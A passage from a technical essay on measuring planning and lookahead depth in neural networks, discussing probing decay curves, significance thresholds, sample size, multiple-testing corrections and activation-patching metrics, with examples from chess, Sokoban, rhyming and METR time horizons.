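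METR attributes the gap to a "flatter logistic success curve". It fits this S-shaped curve to each system's successes and failures, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, the two published points determine it. Between 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, task length grows by a factor of 10.7 and the odds of success fall from four to one to even, so each doubling of length cuts the odds by about a third. Because this slope is gentle, the sensitivity formula predicts a large shift in the horizon when the chosen success rate changes.

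The level can also change which system ranks higher. At 50%, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon that METR had published up to then. At 80%, it was behind OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which reached 32 minutes. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two systems' curves cross between 50% and 80%.

One could also fit a curve to probe scores before applying the cutoff. The fitted curve only falls, so it crosses the cutoff only once. Raw scores can be less regular. By the count of one participant in the LessWrong discussion, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take four to sixteen, so the first-failure and last-success rules could give very different 50% horizons on the raw scores. But the horizon read from a fitted curve also depends on the curve's shape. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*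 (2026) lists the choice of shape among the most important sources of uncertainty, along with the small number of tasks, about 230 to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours.

METR says it does not publish a horizon at 99% because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Wrong labels cause a similar problem for strict probe thresholds. If one label in fifty is wrong, even a probe that is always right will score only 98%, so it would fail a 99% cutoff at every horizon.

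### Depths that end where the test ends

GPT-J's depth of "at least 4" is censored, meaning that researchers know only that it is no smaller than the longest horizon they tested. The term comes from medical statistics. If a patient is still alive when a five-year study ends, doctors know only that he survived for at least five years.

Censoring is common because researchers usually fix the longest horizon before they begin. Pal and colleagues stopped at N = 3, the fourth token ahead, and say it would be interesting to go further. Xu and colleagues stopped at the eighth token, and Bush and colleagues used a 16-step window in Mini PacMan. METR has a related problem with long tasks. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

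Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, criticise earlier work for assuming fixed planning horizons. They look for plans at whatever distance they occur. They break the activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B into many small features and keep those that push the output towards a token the model writes later. Then they suppress these features at an early point. They count it as planning if the next token changes, some token in between changes too, and the later token disappears from the text.

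In one example, the model writes a line of code that sorts a list by the second entry of each item, which requires the index "1" near the end of the line. Features for that "1" are already active when the model is about to write a comma eight tokens earlier, and suppressing them makes the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma. Counting the comma as h = 1, the "1" is at h = 9, so a study that stopped at h = 8 would have missed it from that position.

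This removes the limit on the horizon but keeps the fixed levels. A feature counts as pointing to a later token only if that token is among the top few the feature promotes, and the set of features must account for at least 60% of the model's original prediction. Nainani and colleagues also found that Gemma-2-2B plans on some coding problems and not on others, and they found no planning when it completed a rhyming couplet. A search without a fixed horizon can therefore return a depth of 1 as well as a large depth.

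Lenient cutoffs produce censored depths more often than strict ones, because more of the curve lies above them. In the invented table, the blind-guess cutoff gives "at least 8", while 50% gives exactly 3. This favours strict cutoffs, since the curve is likely to cross them within the range tested. When it doesn't, the reported depth depends partly on where the researcher stopped testing. If one network has a depth of at least 4 and another has a depth of exactly 6, we can't tell which is greater, and a table that lists them as "4" and "6" would mislead its readers.

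### Fifty steps ahead in Sokoban

A strict accuracy level can still give a large lookahead depth. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque and colleagues report that a probe could predict box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

Like the probes of Bush and colleagues, this probe works square by square, but it predicts the direction in which a box will next leave each square, if any does. To turn its predictions into a decay curve, Taufeeque and colleagues checked how many steps before each of the agent's box moves the probe had marked that move correctly.

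The curve stays so high partly because the probe has to predict only which way a box will go, not when. If the agent has settled on a route for its last box, the route may be the same whether the agent starts on it in ten steps or in fifty. The horizon also counts every step the agent takes, including the many it spends walking between boxes, so 50 steps may contain far fewer pushes. This is a good reason not to compare the figure with seven half-moves in chess.

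Two features of the data probably raise the score. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each game, when the plan is still forming. And a move can lie 50 steps ahead only in a game that lasts at least that long. The median solution for the ordinary training levels takes 30 steps, so even though the tests used harder levels, the scores at the far end of the curve come only from long games. The curve also covers only moves that were actually made, so wrongly marking many other squares would not lower a probe's score on it. Those errors would lower the F1 score, which is 86.4 out of 100 for this probe.

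To test whether the agent uses this information, Taufeeque and colleagues edited its activations so that the probe would read a different direction, and watched whether the agent complied. They did the same for three other probes:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box next leaves a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
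| Direction in which the agent next leaves a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Pushing a box against a wall can make a level unsolvable, and the agent tends to refuse such moves. For the best case, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. If the threshold is an effect in at least half of all cases, the box probe fails on the average but passes comfortably in the best case.

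The other rows show that a more accurate probe does not always lead to more successful edits. The probe for the next box has a higher F1 score than the one for the agent's direction, but edits based on it work less often, and neither comes near the box-direction probe. The edits also don't show that the agent uses its plan 50 steps ahead, because Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the box, target or agent currently stood. The results therefore concern moves that start from there. They suspect that some edits failed because the activations for other squares still contained the old plan. The 50 steps are a probing depth, and the experiments give no patching depth to compare with it.

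They also measure the length of the plan in two ways. In one, they start at each box, follow the probe's predicted directions from square to square until the predictions run out, and add up the lengths of these routes. In the other, they count the squares for which the probe predicts any move. A total of 20 squares could be one long route or four short ones, so neither measure can be converted into a lookahead depth.

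Plan length is still useful for following one agent over time. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it receives a small penalty for each step. During these detours the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at matching moments in other games, and Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent mostly walks in circles to gain time for planning. Plan length alone could not support this conclusion, because it includes every square the probe marks, right or wrong. But the F1 score also rose faster during the detours, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60, so the plans were becoming more accurate as well as longer.

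## Significance tests and sample size

The above-chance rule counts any lead over the reference level, but on a limited number of test positions a probe can gain a small lead by luck. A significance test sets the cutoff high enough to make luck an unlikely explanation:

depth = the largest h for which s(h) > r(h) + z × SE

SE is the standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies from one random sample of test positions to another. A larger multiplier z makes the test stricter. With z = 1.645, a probe whose true accuracy equals the reference level would pass about 5% of the time. This is a one-sided 5% test, because only scores above the reference level count.

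If the probe is scored as right or wrong on each of n independent positions, the standard error at the reference level r is √(r(1 − r)/n). Testing more positions lowers the cutoff, so the depth read off the curve depends on the sample size as well as the network.

### The same network with 50, 200 and 5,000 positions

Suppose three researchers test the invented chess network, one on 50 positions, one on 200 and one on 5,000, and all get the scores in the table. They use the untrained network's 0.15 as the reference level and treat it as exact.

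| Positions | Standard error at 0.15 | Score required | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.233 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 0.192 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.158 | 7 |

The network scores 0.22 at h = 6, which fails with 50 positions and passes with 200. Its 0.18 at h = 7 passes only with 5,000. Solving the inequality for n shows how many positions a horizon needs before it passes:

n > z² × r(1 − r) / (s(h) − r)²

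The lead of 0.07 at h = 6 requires 71 positions to be significant, and the lead of 0.03 at h = 7 requires 384. The depth can't reach 8 with any number of positions, because the value at h = 8 is 0.14, which is below the reference level.

An exponential decay curve has no such limit. The lead needed for significance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many positions halves it and adds 0.69τ to the measured depth. With τ = 4, using a hundred times as many positions would add about nine steps, with no change in the network.

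Real samples would not reproduce the table exactly. If the true accuracies at h = 6 and h = 7 are 0.22 and 0.18, a study of 200 positions will miss the effect at h = 6 about one time in six and detect the effect at h = 7 about one time in three. Two laboratories could therefore run the same experiment and report depths of 5 and 7. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives 0.8 as the usual minimum for a reliable decision. Reaching 0.8 at h = 7 would take about 920 positions.

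The standard error formula is also only approximate in small samples. With 50 positions, it sets the passing score at 12 right answers, but by exact calculation a probe with a true accuracy of 0.15 would get 12 or more right 6.3% of the time. Keeping that rate below 5% requires 13 right answers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and one of its examples is a tool-use test with 20 questions.

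The reference level is usually measured too, so it has its own sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the difference between two independent scores as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If the researchers measured the untrained network's 0.15 on a separate sample of the same size, h = 6 would need 166 positions instead of 71, and h = 7 would need 828 instead of 384.

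### 21,000 tokens from 200 texts

Ma and Rui's large sample let them measure the accuracy of their probes for ordinary text precisely. They had each model continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. They trained the probes on 1,000 of the continuations and tested them on the other 200, which contained about 21,000 tokens. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of true accuracies compatible with a score, extend only about 0.005 on either side of it, and Ma and Rui call the curves "essentially noise-free".

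At eight tokens ahead, the interval overlaps the word-frequency baseline at every layer of all three models, so by the significance rule, the depth on ordinary text is below eight tokens.

The interval of 0.005 assumes that the 21,000 tokens are independent, but each text supplies about 105 of them. Tokens from one text share a subject and a style, and a text that repeats itself is easy to predict throughout. If each text supplies m tokens and the correlation between results in the same text is ρ, the sample is worth only

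n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. With m = 105 and a correlation of just 0.05, the divisor is 6.2, so 21,000 tokens are worth about 3,400, and the interval widens from 0.005 to about 0.012. The 0.05 is only an illustration. With a correlation of 0.01 the sample would be worth about 10,000 tokens, and with perfect correlation it would be worth 200, one for each text.

Miller gives a version of this correction for groups of unequal size and applies it to real tests of language models. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one, so the 9,622 questions were equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The size of the correction is hard to guess in advance but easy to compute if researchers record which text each item came from.

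Ma and Rui's conclusion about eight tokens still holds, since a wider interval overlaps the baseline even more. But they can now rule out only larger effects, because the probes' true lead could be nearly two percentage points, compared with at most about one under the narrow interval.

When a small lead passes the test, dependence between positions can change the depth read off the curve. If the invented study's 5,000 positions came from 100 games, with 50 positions each and a correlation of 0.3 within a game, they would count as only about 320 independent positions. The lead at h = 7 needs 384 to pass the test, so the depth would fall from 7 to 6.

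### Rhymes and model size

Ma and Rui had far fewer test items for the rhyming couplets. They kept 200 of the 1,200 couplets that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for testing. With 200 items, a 95% interval can extend about 0.07 on either side of the estimate, 14 times as far as in the general-text experiment.

That is precise enough to detect a large effect. Probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word, about eight tokens later, far better than the general-text probes predicted the eighth token ahead. In the largest model of each family, they also beat probes at the later positions, and at the best layers the intervals did not overlap. The first line makes the task easier by limiting the possible rhymes, but this can't explain why a probe does better at the line break than at tokens closer to the rhyme word.

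To compare models, Ma and Rui subtracted the probe's accuracy at the first token of the second line from its accuracy at the line break, and took the largest gap across layers. For the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and the Llama-3 models from 1 to 8 billion, the interval around this gap includes zero. The largest model in each family has a clearly positive gap. In Gemma-3, the gap is positive at every size and rises from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Ma and Rui conclude that these representations emerge with scale.

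*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Low statistical power could produce the same pattern in Qwen3 and Llama-3 even if the smaller models have the ability. With 200 couplets and accuracies near one half, the confidence interval around a difference is about ±0.10, assuming the two scores are independent. The interval for Gemma-3's smallest gap, 0.11, would barely exclude zero. A test of this size would usually miss a true gap of 0.05 in a small Qwen3 model, and detecting it with a power of 0.8 would take roughly 1,570 couplets. So the gap may be absent in the smaller models, or it may grow steadily with model size and become detectable only in the largest.

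A similar dispute concerns emergent abilities in general. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues that sudden jumps can come from all-or-nothing scores. Performance may jump when researchers count only exact answers, yet improve smoothly when they look at the probabilities of the right tokens. Sorting gaps by whether their intervals include zero is also an all-or-nothing measure.

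Some thresholds are real, however. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a network can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Ma and Rui's patching results, in which only the largest Gemma-3 model responded at the line break, also look more like a threshold than their probing results do.

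Showing that a gap grows with model size requires testing the difference between the gaps. In Gemma-3 that difference is 0.27, roughly ±0.14, so growth is well supported. The smallest model already has a positive gap, so the result is not evidence that the gap appears suddenly. The same test could easily fail elsewhere. If a small model had a gap of 0.08 and a large one 0.15, only the larger gap's interval would exclude zero, but the difference would be 0.07 ± 0.14, an interval that includes zero.

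Ma and Rui call their interval conservative, meaning wider than necessary. They did not save which couplets each probe got right, so they could not account for both probes being tested on the same couplets. If both tend to fail on the same difficult couplets, much of the variation cancels in the difference between their accuracies. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results would narrow the interval from ±0.10 to ±0.07.

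McNemar's test, which *On the data requirements of probing* uses to compare probes, looks only at the items that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that on 200 couplets the line-break probe alone is right 30 times and the other probe alone is right 14 times, a gap of 0.08. The test statistic is (30 − 14)²/(30 + 14), or about 5.8, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Treating the scores as independent would give an interval of about 0.08 ± 0.10, which includes zero. Some of the gaps in the smaller models might therefore be significant in a paired test. For such comparisons, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, takes a table of results for each item instead of two overall scores.

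Choosing the layer with the largest gap, by contrast, biases the result upward, because the largest of many noisy gaps will usually be above zero even if no layer has a true gap. Larger models generally have more layers, so this bias alone could make the gap grow a little with size, but it is unlikely to account for much of Gemma-3's 0.38. Choosing the layer on half of the couplets and measuring the gap on the other half would remove the bias.

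The number of training examples matters as well. Each activation in these large models contains more than 5,000 numbers, and a probe trained on only 1,000 couplets may miss information that a larger training set would reveal. Ma and Rui compute their probing intervals from the size of the test set alone, so the intervals show how precisely they measured the trained probe's performance, but not how much a larger training set might improve it.

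### Reading a failed test

The true accuracy at a horizon may be well above the reference level even if the horizon fails a significance test. With 50 positions, the invented network's accuracy of 0.22 at h = 6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.35, using Wilson's method, which Ma and Rui also use for probe accuracies. The true accuracy could therefore be below the reference level or more than twice that level.

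The interval also shows when there is good evidence that a lead is absent. At h = 8 the network scores 0.14. With 50 positions, the interval extends to about 0.26, so a lead of 11 percentage points remains possible. With 5,000 positions it ends at 0.15, which leaves almost no room for a lead. The horizon fails the test at both sample sizes, but only the larger sample supports the claim that the probe finds nothing there beyond the reference level.

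Readers often judge a difference by whether two confidence intervals overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference itself. Suppose the trained and untrained networks are tested on separate samples of 300 positions. At h = 6 the intervals run from 0.173 to 0.267 and from 0.110 to 0.190. They overlap, but the difference is 0.07 ± 0.062, which excludes zero. For the intervals not to overlap, the difference must exceed 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B). For the test to be significant, it must exceed only 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is always smaller. If both networks are tested on the same positions, a paired test may detect an even smaller difference.

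### Testing many horizons

Testing more horizons raises the chance of a false positive. If a network held no information at any of eight horizons and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Under the last-success rule, a single false positive at h = 8 gives a depth of 8.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With eight horizons, each test allows a false positive only 0.625% of the time, and the critical z rises from 1.645 to about 2.50. The depths with 50, 200 and 5,000 positions are still 5, 6 and 7, but h = 6 now needs 163 positions instead of 71. Testing more horizons therefore makes each test harder to pass, so if a researcher adds horizons 9 to 20, horizon 6 may no longer be significant.

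Testing in a fixed order avoids this problem. The researcher tests h = 1, h = 2 and so on, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. She can report too great a depth only if the first horizon at which the network truly has no lead passes its test. She tests that horizon at most once, so the chance of this mistake is at most 5%, however many horizons she planned to test.

This gives the first-failure rule a good statistical justification, but the order of testing has to suit the network. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' path-finding models, the second intermediate point was easier to detect than the first, and a failure at the first would have ended the procedure before it tested the second. On a long curve, one unlucky sample at an early horizon could also end the procedure too soon.

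The false discovery rate method, another popular correction, suits decay curves badly. It limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. Each test has a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect. A researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts the first k tests as significant.

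Suppose five of eight horizons have very small p-values. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at the 0.05 level, the sixth then needs a p-value of only 0.0375, whereas Bonferroni would require 0.00625. Strong results at near horizons therefore make it easier for a doubtful, more distant horizon to pass, and the doubtful horizons determine the lookahead depth. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, shows this problem by simulating 15 groups with no effect and 5 with one. False positives among the 15 became more common as the effect in the other 5 grew.

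### Onset times in brain recordings

Rousselet studies a question much like that of lookahead depth. Neuroscientists record electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) after showing people two kinds of picture, for example, and want to know when the brain's responses begin to differ. Because this may involve testing hundreds of moments, many neuroscientists use a cluster-based permutation test. They group neighbouring moments that pass a first threshold, add up the test statistics in each group, and compare the sums with those they get after shuffling the labels of the recordings.

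Each cluster receives a single p-value. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data*, note that a significant result does not establish when the effect starts or ends, though researchers often report its edges as if it did. Following this advice, *Temporal Dynamics of Sensitivity to Second-Order Facial Relations* uses the test to look for differences within half a second of a picture's appearance, but does not infer their onset or duration from it.

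The same test on a decay curve could group horizons 4 to 7 into one significant cluster. This would be evidence that there is information somewhere in that range, but not that the lookahead depth is 7.

Rousselet measured how far off such readings are by simulating an effect that began at 160 milliseconds and grew gradually, so it was weakest at its onset, as a decay curve is at its far end. The cluster test typically placed the onset 34 milliseconds late with 50 trials per condition and 18 milliseconds late with 150. Taking the median onset of 20 simulated participants with 50 trials each made the estimate far less variable but left it 34 milliseconds late. Averaging the depths from many small probing studies would likewise give a stable estimate that is still too small.

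Computing a p-value at every moment does not solve the problem. Correcting with the maximum statistic (comparing each moment with the largest value that shuffled data produce anywhere) limits false positives at each moment, but it placed the onset 44 milliseconds late because it is strict. Rousselet argues that an onset is a contrast between moments without an effect and moments with one, and that testing each moment separately does not measure this contrast.

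The objection applies to the invented depth of 6. With 200 positions, h = 6 passes at 0.22 and h = 7 fails at 0.18. The difference is 0.04, with an interval of about ±0.08 if one treats the two scores as independent, so the boundary falls between two horizons whose scores are not distinguishable with this much data.

Rousselet had more success with an algorithm that detects the point where a series changes, though its estimate was still 24 milliseconds late. A method like this might work on the sudden drop in Xu and colleagues' Parity task, but not on a smooth decline.

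### From a significant dose to a benchmark dose

Toxicologists long relied on a measure very similar to a lookahead depth set by a significance test, the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). They give groups of animals different doses of a substance and look for harm. The NOAEL is the highest tested dose with no evidence of harm, and at the next dose up the harm is statistically significant. A study with few animals is less likely to detect harm, so it tends to give a higher NOAEL and make the substance look safer. Similarly, a probing study with few positions makes a network's lookahead seem shallower.

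*Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), explains that the size of the effect at the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) remains unknown. For outcomes that an animal either has or doesn't have, such as a tumour, the undetected increase may exceed 10%. EFSA has preferred the benchmark dose method since 2009.

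Here toxicologists choose the size of the effect first, fit curves to all the data, and estimate the dose that produces that effect. They also report an interval around the dose. For yes-or-no outcomes, EFSA's usual choice is an extra risk of 10%:

extra risk = (risk at the dose − risk without it) / (1 − risk without it)

If accuracy takes the place of risk, this is the same as setting the cutoff at a share q of the distance from the reference level to a perfect score. For the invented network, q = 10% gives a cutoff of 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.235. With a straight line between neighbouring points, the curve crosses it at 5.85. Moving the cutoff up and down by 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95% interval for the crossing:

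| Positions | Depth by significance | Benchmark horizon | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5.85 | 4.7 to beyond 8 |
| 200 | 6 | 5.85 | 5.3 to 7.1 |
| 5,000 | 7 | 5.85 | 5.7 to 6.0 |

Adding positions narrows the interval but does not tend to increase the estimate. The interval also shows that 50 positions provide very little information about how far this network looks ahead, which a reader could not tell from the depth of 5 alone.

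Regulators use the lower end of the interval because it is the cautious choice for a safe dose. For lookahead, the cautious end depends on the claim. A claim that a network looks at least five steps ahead should be based on the lower end, and a claim that it can't look past seven should be based on the upper end.

The method still needs independent data or a correction for dependence. More and colleagues warn that ignoring similarities between animals from the same litter makes standard errors too small. The same problem arises with tokens from the same text. More and colleagues' standard curves also only rise or only fall, so they would be a poor fit for a chess curve that dips at the opponent's moves.

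Someone also has to choose the effect size. EFSA adopted 10% partly because it was the smallest increase that most studies could detect as significant, so even this figure partly reflects the limits of ordinary experiments. For continuous measurements, such as body weight, EFSA asks experts to justify what size of change matters biologically. If they can't, the measurement should not be used to set a safe intake. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on how large a lead must be to matter. Lowering the effect size from 10% to 5% raises the invented network's benchmark horizon from 5.85 to about 6.7.

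## Effect sizes from activation patching

Patching studies need a minimum effect size even more than probing studies do, because some use so many positions that almost any effect is statistically significant. A horizon then counts towards the lookahead depth only if disturbing the network's information about it changes the output by at least that minimum. The measured depth therefore depends on the minimum chosen and on the unit used to measure the change.

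### From two boards to a curve

Jenner and colleagues start from a clean board, a puzzle that the chess network solves. To make a corrupted board, they add a pawn, remove a pawn or move some other piece to an empty square, which gives a few hundred candidates in a typical position. They keep the candidates that push the network's probability for the previously best move below 10% but barely lower that move's odds in a much weaker chess network. They also drop boards on which the player is clearly better off, since the old move may look worse there only because a far better one has appeared. From the rest, they pick the board that changes the weak network's preferences least, so that ideally only a strong player would notice why the old move no longer works.

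They then copy one square's activation at one layer from the corrupted board's run into the clean board's run, and record how far the log-odds of the best move fall. They repeat this for other squares and layers, and average the drops over the puzzles.

If the network gives the best move a probability p, its log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the log-odds reduction is L on the clean board minus L after patching. To get a decay curve, the researcher looks up where the half-move at horizon h lands in each puzzle and averages the effects of patching that square.

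The curve depends on which layer is patched. In early layers, patching has the largest effect at the square that differs between the boards. In late layers, it has the largest effect at the square where the first half-move lands, because the network computes a move's score from the final activations at the squares where the move starts and ends. The effect at h = 1 is therefore large whether or not the network looks ahead.

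In the middle layers, patching the square of the third half-move has an unusually large effect. At layer 10, it reduces the log-odds of the best move by 1.88 ± 0.04 on average (± two standard errors). Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, which exclude the corrupted square and the squares of the first and third half-moves. Those largest effects average only 0.55 ± 0.01. The comparison is strict because the most influential square is chosen separately for each puzzle.

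The effect size also depends on how much of the network the researcher overwrites. Cruz patched single attention heads, the components that move information between squares. In three-move puzzles, the largest average effect for any head was 0.73. The effect for the third half-move would pass a cutoff of 1.0 when researchers patch whole squares, but no single head's effect would.

### What a reduction of 1.88 does to a probability

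A reduction of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.6. What this does to the probability depends on where it starts, and in these puzzles it always starts at 50% or higher:

| Probability before patching | After a reduction of 1.88 | After a reduction of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 37% |
| 80% | 38% | 70% |
| 95% | 74% | 92% |
| 99% | 94% | 98% |

Suppose a researcher requires the probability to fall by at least 10 percentage points. In a puzzle where the network was 99% sure, the third half-move's square fails because the probability drops by only 5 points. In a puzzle that starts at 50%, an unimportant square with a log-odds effect of 0.55 passes because the probability drops by 13 points. With a cutoff of 1.0 in log-odds, the third half-move's square passes and the unimportant square fails.

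The argument for log-odds comes from how the network produces its probabilities. It first gives each legal move m a score z(m), called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It follows that

L(m) = z(m) − ln(sum of e^z(j) over all other moves j)

If a component adds 2 to the logit of the best move and doesn't change the others, removing it lowers the move's log-odds by exactly 2, however confident the network was. This consistency makes log-odds useful for studying the network's internal workings. Probability matters more for studying its play, since a network still plays the same move when that move's probability falls from 99% to 94%.

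The formula also shows that log-odds can fall because a rival move has gained probability. Cruz found that the effect of the "other" squares rose markedly at the last layer, usually because of the square of the network's top move on the corrupted board. Copying in that square's activation promotes the rival move directly, so the resulting drop in log-odds is not evidence that the network was looking ahead.

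(Cruz's main text describes the measure as a fall in log-probability, although his formula uses log-odds. Near certainty the two are very different. Going from 99% to 94% is a fall of 1.88 in log-odds but only about 0.05 in log-probability.)

### Ninety-four standard errors

The margin of 0.04 implies a standard error of about 0.02, so the average effect of 1.88 is about 94 standard errors from zero. If the roughly 22,500 puzzles are independent, the standard deviation among them is about 0.02 × √22,500 = 3, so the average effect is only about 0.6 standard deviations. On average, the network clearly depends on the third half-move's square, but the size of the effect varies widely from puzzle to puzzle. If the effects followed a normal distribution, patching would leave the best move's odds unchanged or higher in about a quarter of the puzzles.

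A significance test is of little use as a cutoff here. With a standard deviation of 3, even an average reduction of 0.033 would be significant at the 5% level, though it lowers a probability only from 50% to 49.2%. Jenner and colleagues warn that unknown systematic errors could be much larger than the statistical ones, for example if the automatic procedure for choosing corrupted boards favours certain kinds of position.

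Some of the other results are reported as the share of puzzles in which an effect passes a fixed size. In one experiment, cutting a single connection in one attention head, from the square of the third half-move to that of the first, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This share shows how often the effect is large, which can't be read from an average of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 3.

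### Metrics that disagree

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the choice of metric matters. In one task, the language model GPT-2 XL completed facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They copied activations from the original sentence into an altered one and compared the effect at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens. When they altered the sentence by swapping in a similar subject, the effect at the last token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference (the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one).

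Altering sentences by adding random noise to the subject gave a ratio of 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the two metrics disagreed about which tokens mattered more. If those token positions were horizons on a decay curve, changing the metric could change which of them passed a cutoff.

Probability can also hide effects, because it can't fall below zero. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda studied sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Two attention heads are known to make the right name less likely. In the altered sentences, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which here meant a fall of 0.027. One of the two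 heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so it was not detected. Both heads were detected when the effect was measured by logit difference.

In the chess experiments, the problem is instead at the top of the probability scale. If the network is already 99% sure of the best move, a patch that helps it can add at most one percentage point. Cruz avoids this by using log-odds, which matters in his puzzles with two good first moves. In those puzzles, patching the third half-move of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. A rule that counts only reductions would ignore this effect, even though we would expect it from a network that compares two lines.

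The two-standard-deviation rule has its own drawback as a cutoff for lookahead. It tests whether a component's effect is unusual compared with the others, so some component nearly always passes, even when all the effects are small. If the effects followed a normal distribution, about one in 22 would pass.

Zhang and Nanda also divide the logit difference by the total gap between the two runs, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch accounts for the whole gap. For log-odds in chess, the equivalent is

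share = (L_clean − L_patched) / (L_clean − L_corrupted)

Suppose the best move has a probability of 10% on the corrupted board. If its probability on the clean board is 50%, the gap in log odds is 2.2, and a reduction of 1.88 is 86% of that gap. If its probability on the clean board is 99%, the gap is 6.8, and the same reduction is only 28%. A researcher who required a reduction of at least half the gap would count the third half-move in the first case and reject it in the second.

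Even a normalised effect does not show whether the output changed. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, give some examples from the language model Gemma2 9B. They steered the model towards a new rhyme by adding a vector to its activations. Then they ran it without steering, but gave two attention heads the activations they had had under steering. The logit differences below are positive if the model prefers the steered wording at a chosen point in the line:

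| Change of rhyme | No steering | Two heads patched | Full steering | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "-ain" to "-ick" | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| From "-ight" to "-ing" | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

A cutoff of 60% accepts only the second example. A rule that requires the model to change its preference accepts only the first.

### The fifth and seventh half-moves

Cruz extended the chess experiment to later half-moves, reusing the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues for the fifth and collecting about 2,200 longer ones for the seventh. Patching the fifth half-move's square had a non-negligible effect in most groups of puzzles, though its size varied greatly between groups. At the seventh, he describes the effect as "small but not negligible" for most groups. He bases his claim that the network considers up to seven moves on this effect and the weak probing signal at the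 same depth.

Cruz judges these effects by eye from plots, without setting a numerical cutoff. His phrase "small but not negligible" suggests a cutoff only slightly above zero, far below the standard that the third half-move met. To meet that standard, the seventh half-move's square would need a larger effect than the most influential of the remaining squares. A stricter reader could therefore take a depth of 3 or 5 from the same plots.

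The shaded bands in Cruz's plots cover the middle 50% or 90% of puzzles, so a band can include zero even when the average is well above it. To set a cutoff that separates small real effects from chance, a reader would need the standard error of the average. Cruz analyses groups with as few as about 50 puzzles. If the effects in such a group had the standard deviation of 3 estimated above, the average would have to be at least 0.70 to be significant. Weak effects probably vary less than that, but in the smallest groups an average effect of a few tenths could still be due to chance.

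A different experiment gives some support for lookahead to the seventh half-move. Cruz switched off individual connections in the same attention head that Jenner and colleagues had studied. In three groups of seven-move puzzles, the connection from the seventh half-move's square to the first one's square had a small but non-negligible role. So information at the seventh half-move's square seems able to reach the square where the network determines its current move.

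The selection of the puzzles may make the seventh half-move look weaker or stronger than it is. Cruz required the network to give at least 50% probability to each of the first three half-moves, but not to the later ones. In some puzzles, the network may be looking ahead to a different seventh half-move than the official one, and patching the official square would then have little effect. On the other hand, he had to relax the difficulty filters to get enough long puzzles. Easier puzzles may need less lookahead, and in some of them the late square could matter for reasons unrelated to the seventh half-move.

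### Gaps at the opponent's replies

The first-failure depth stays at 1 because there is no significant direct effect at the opponent's replies. The seventh half-move raises the last-success depth from 5 to 7.

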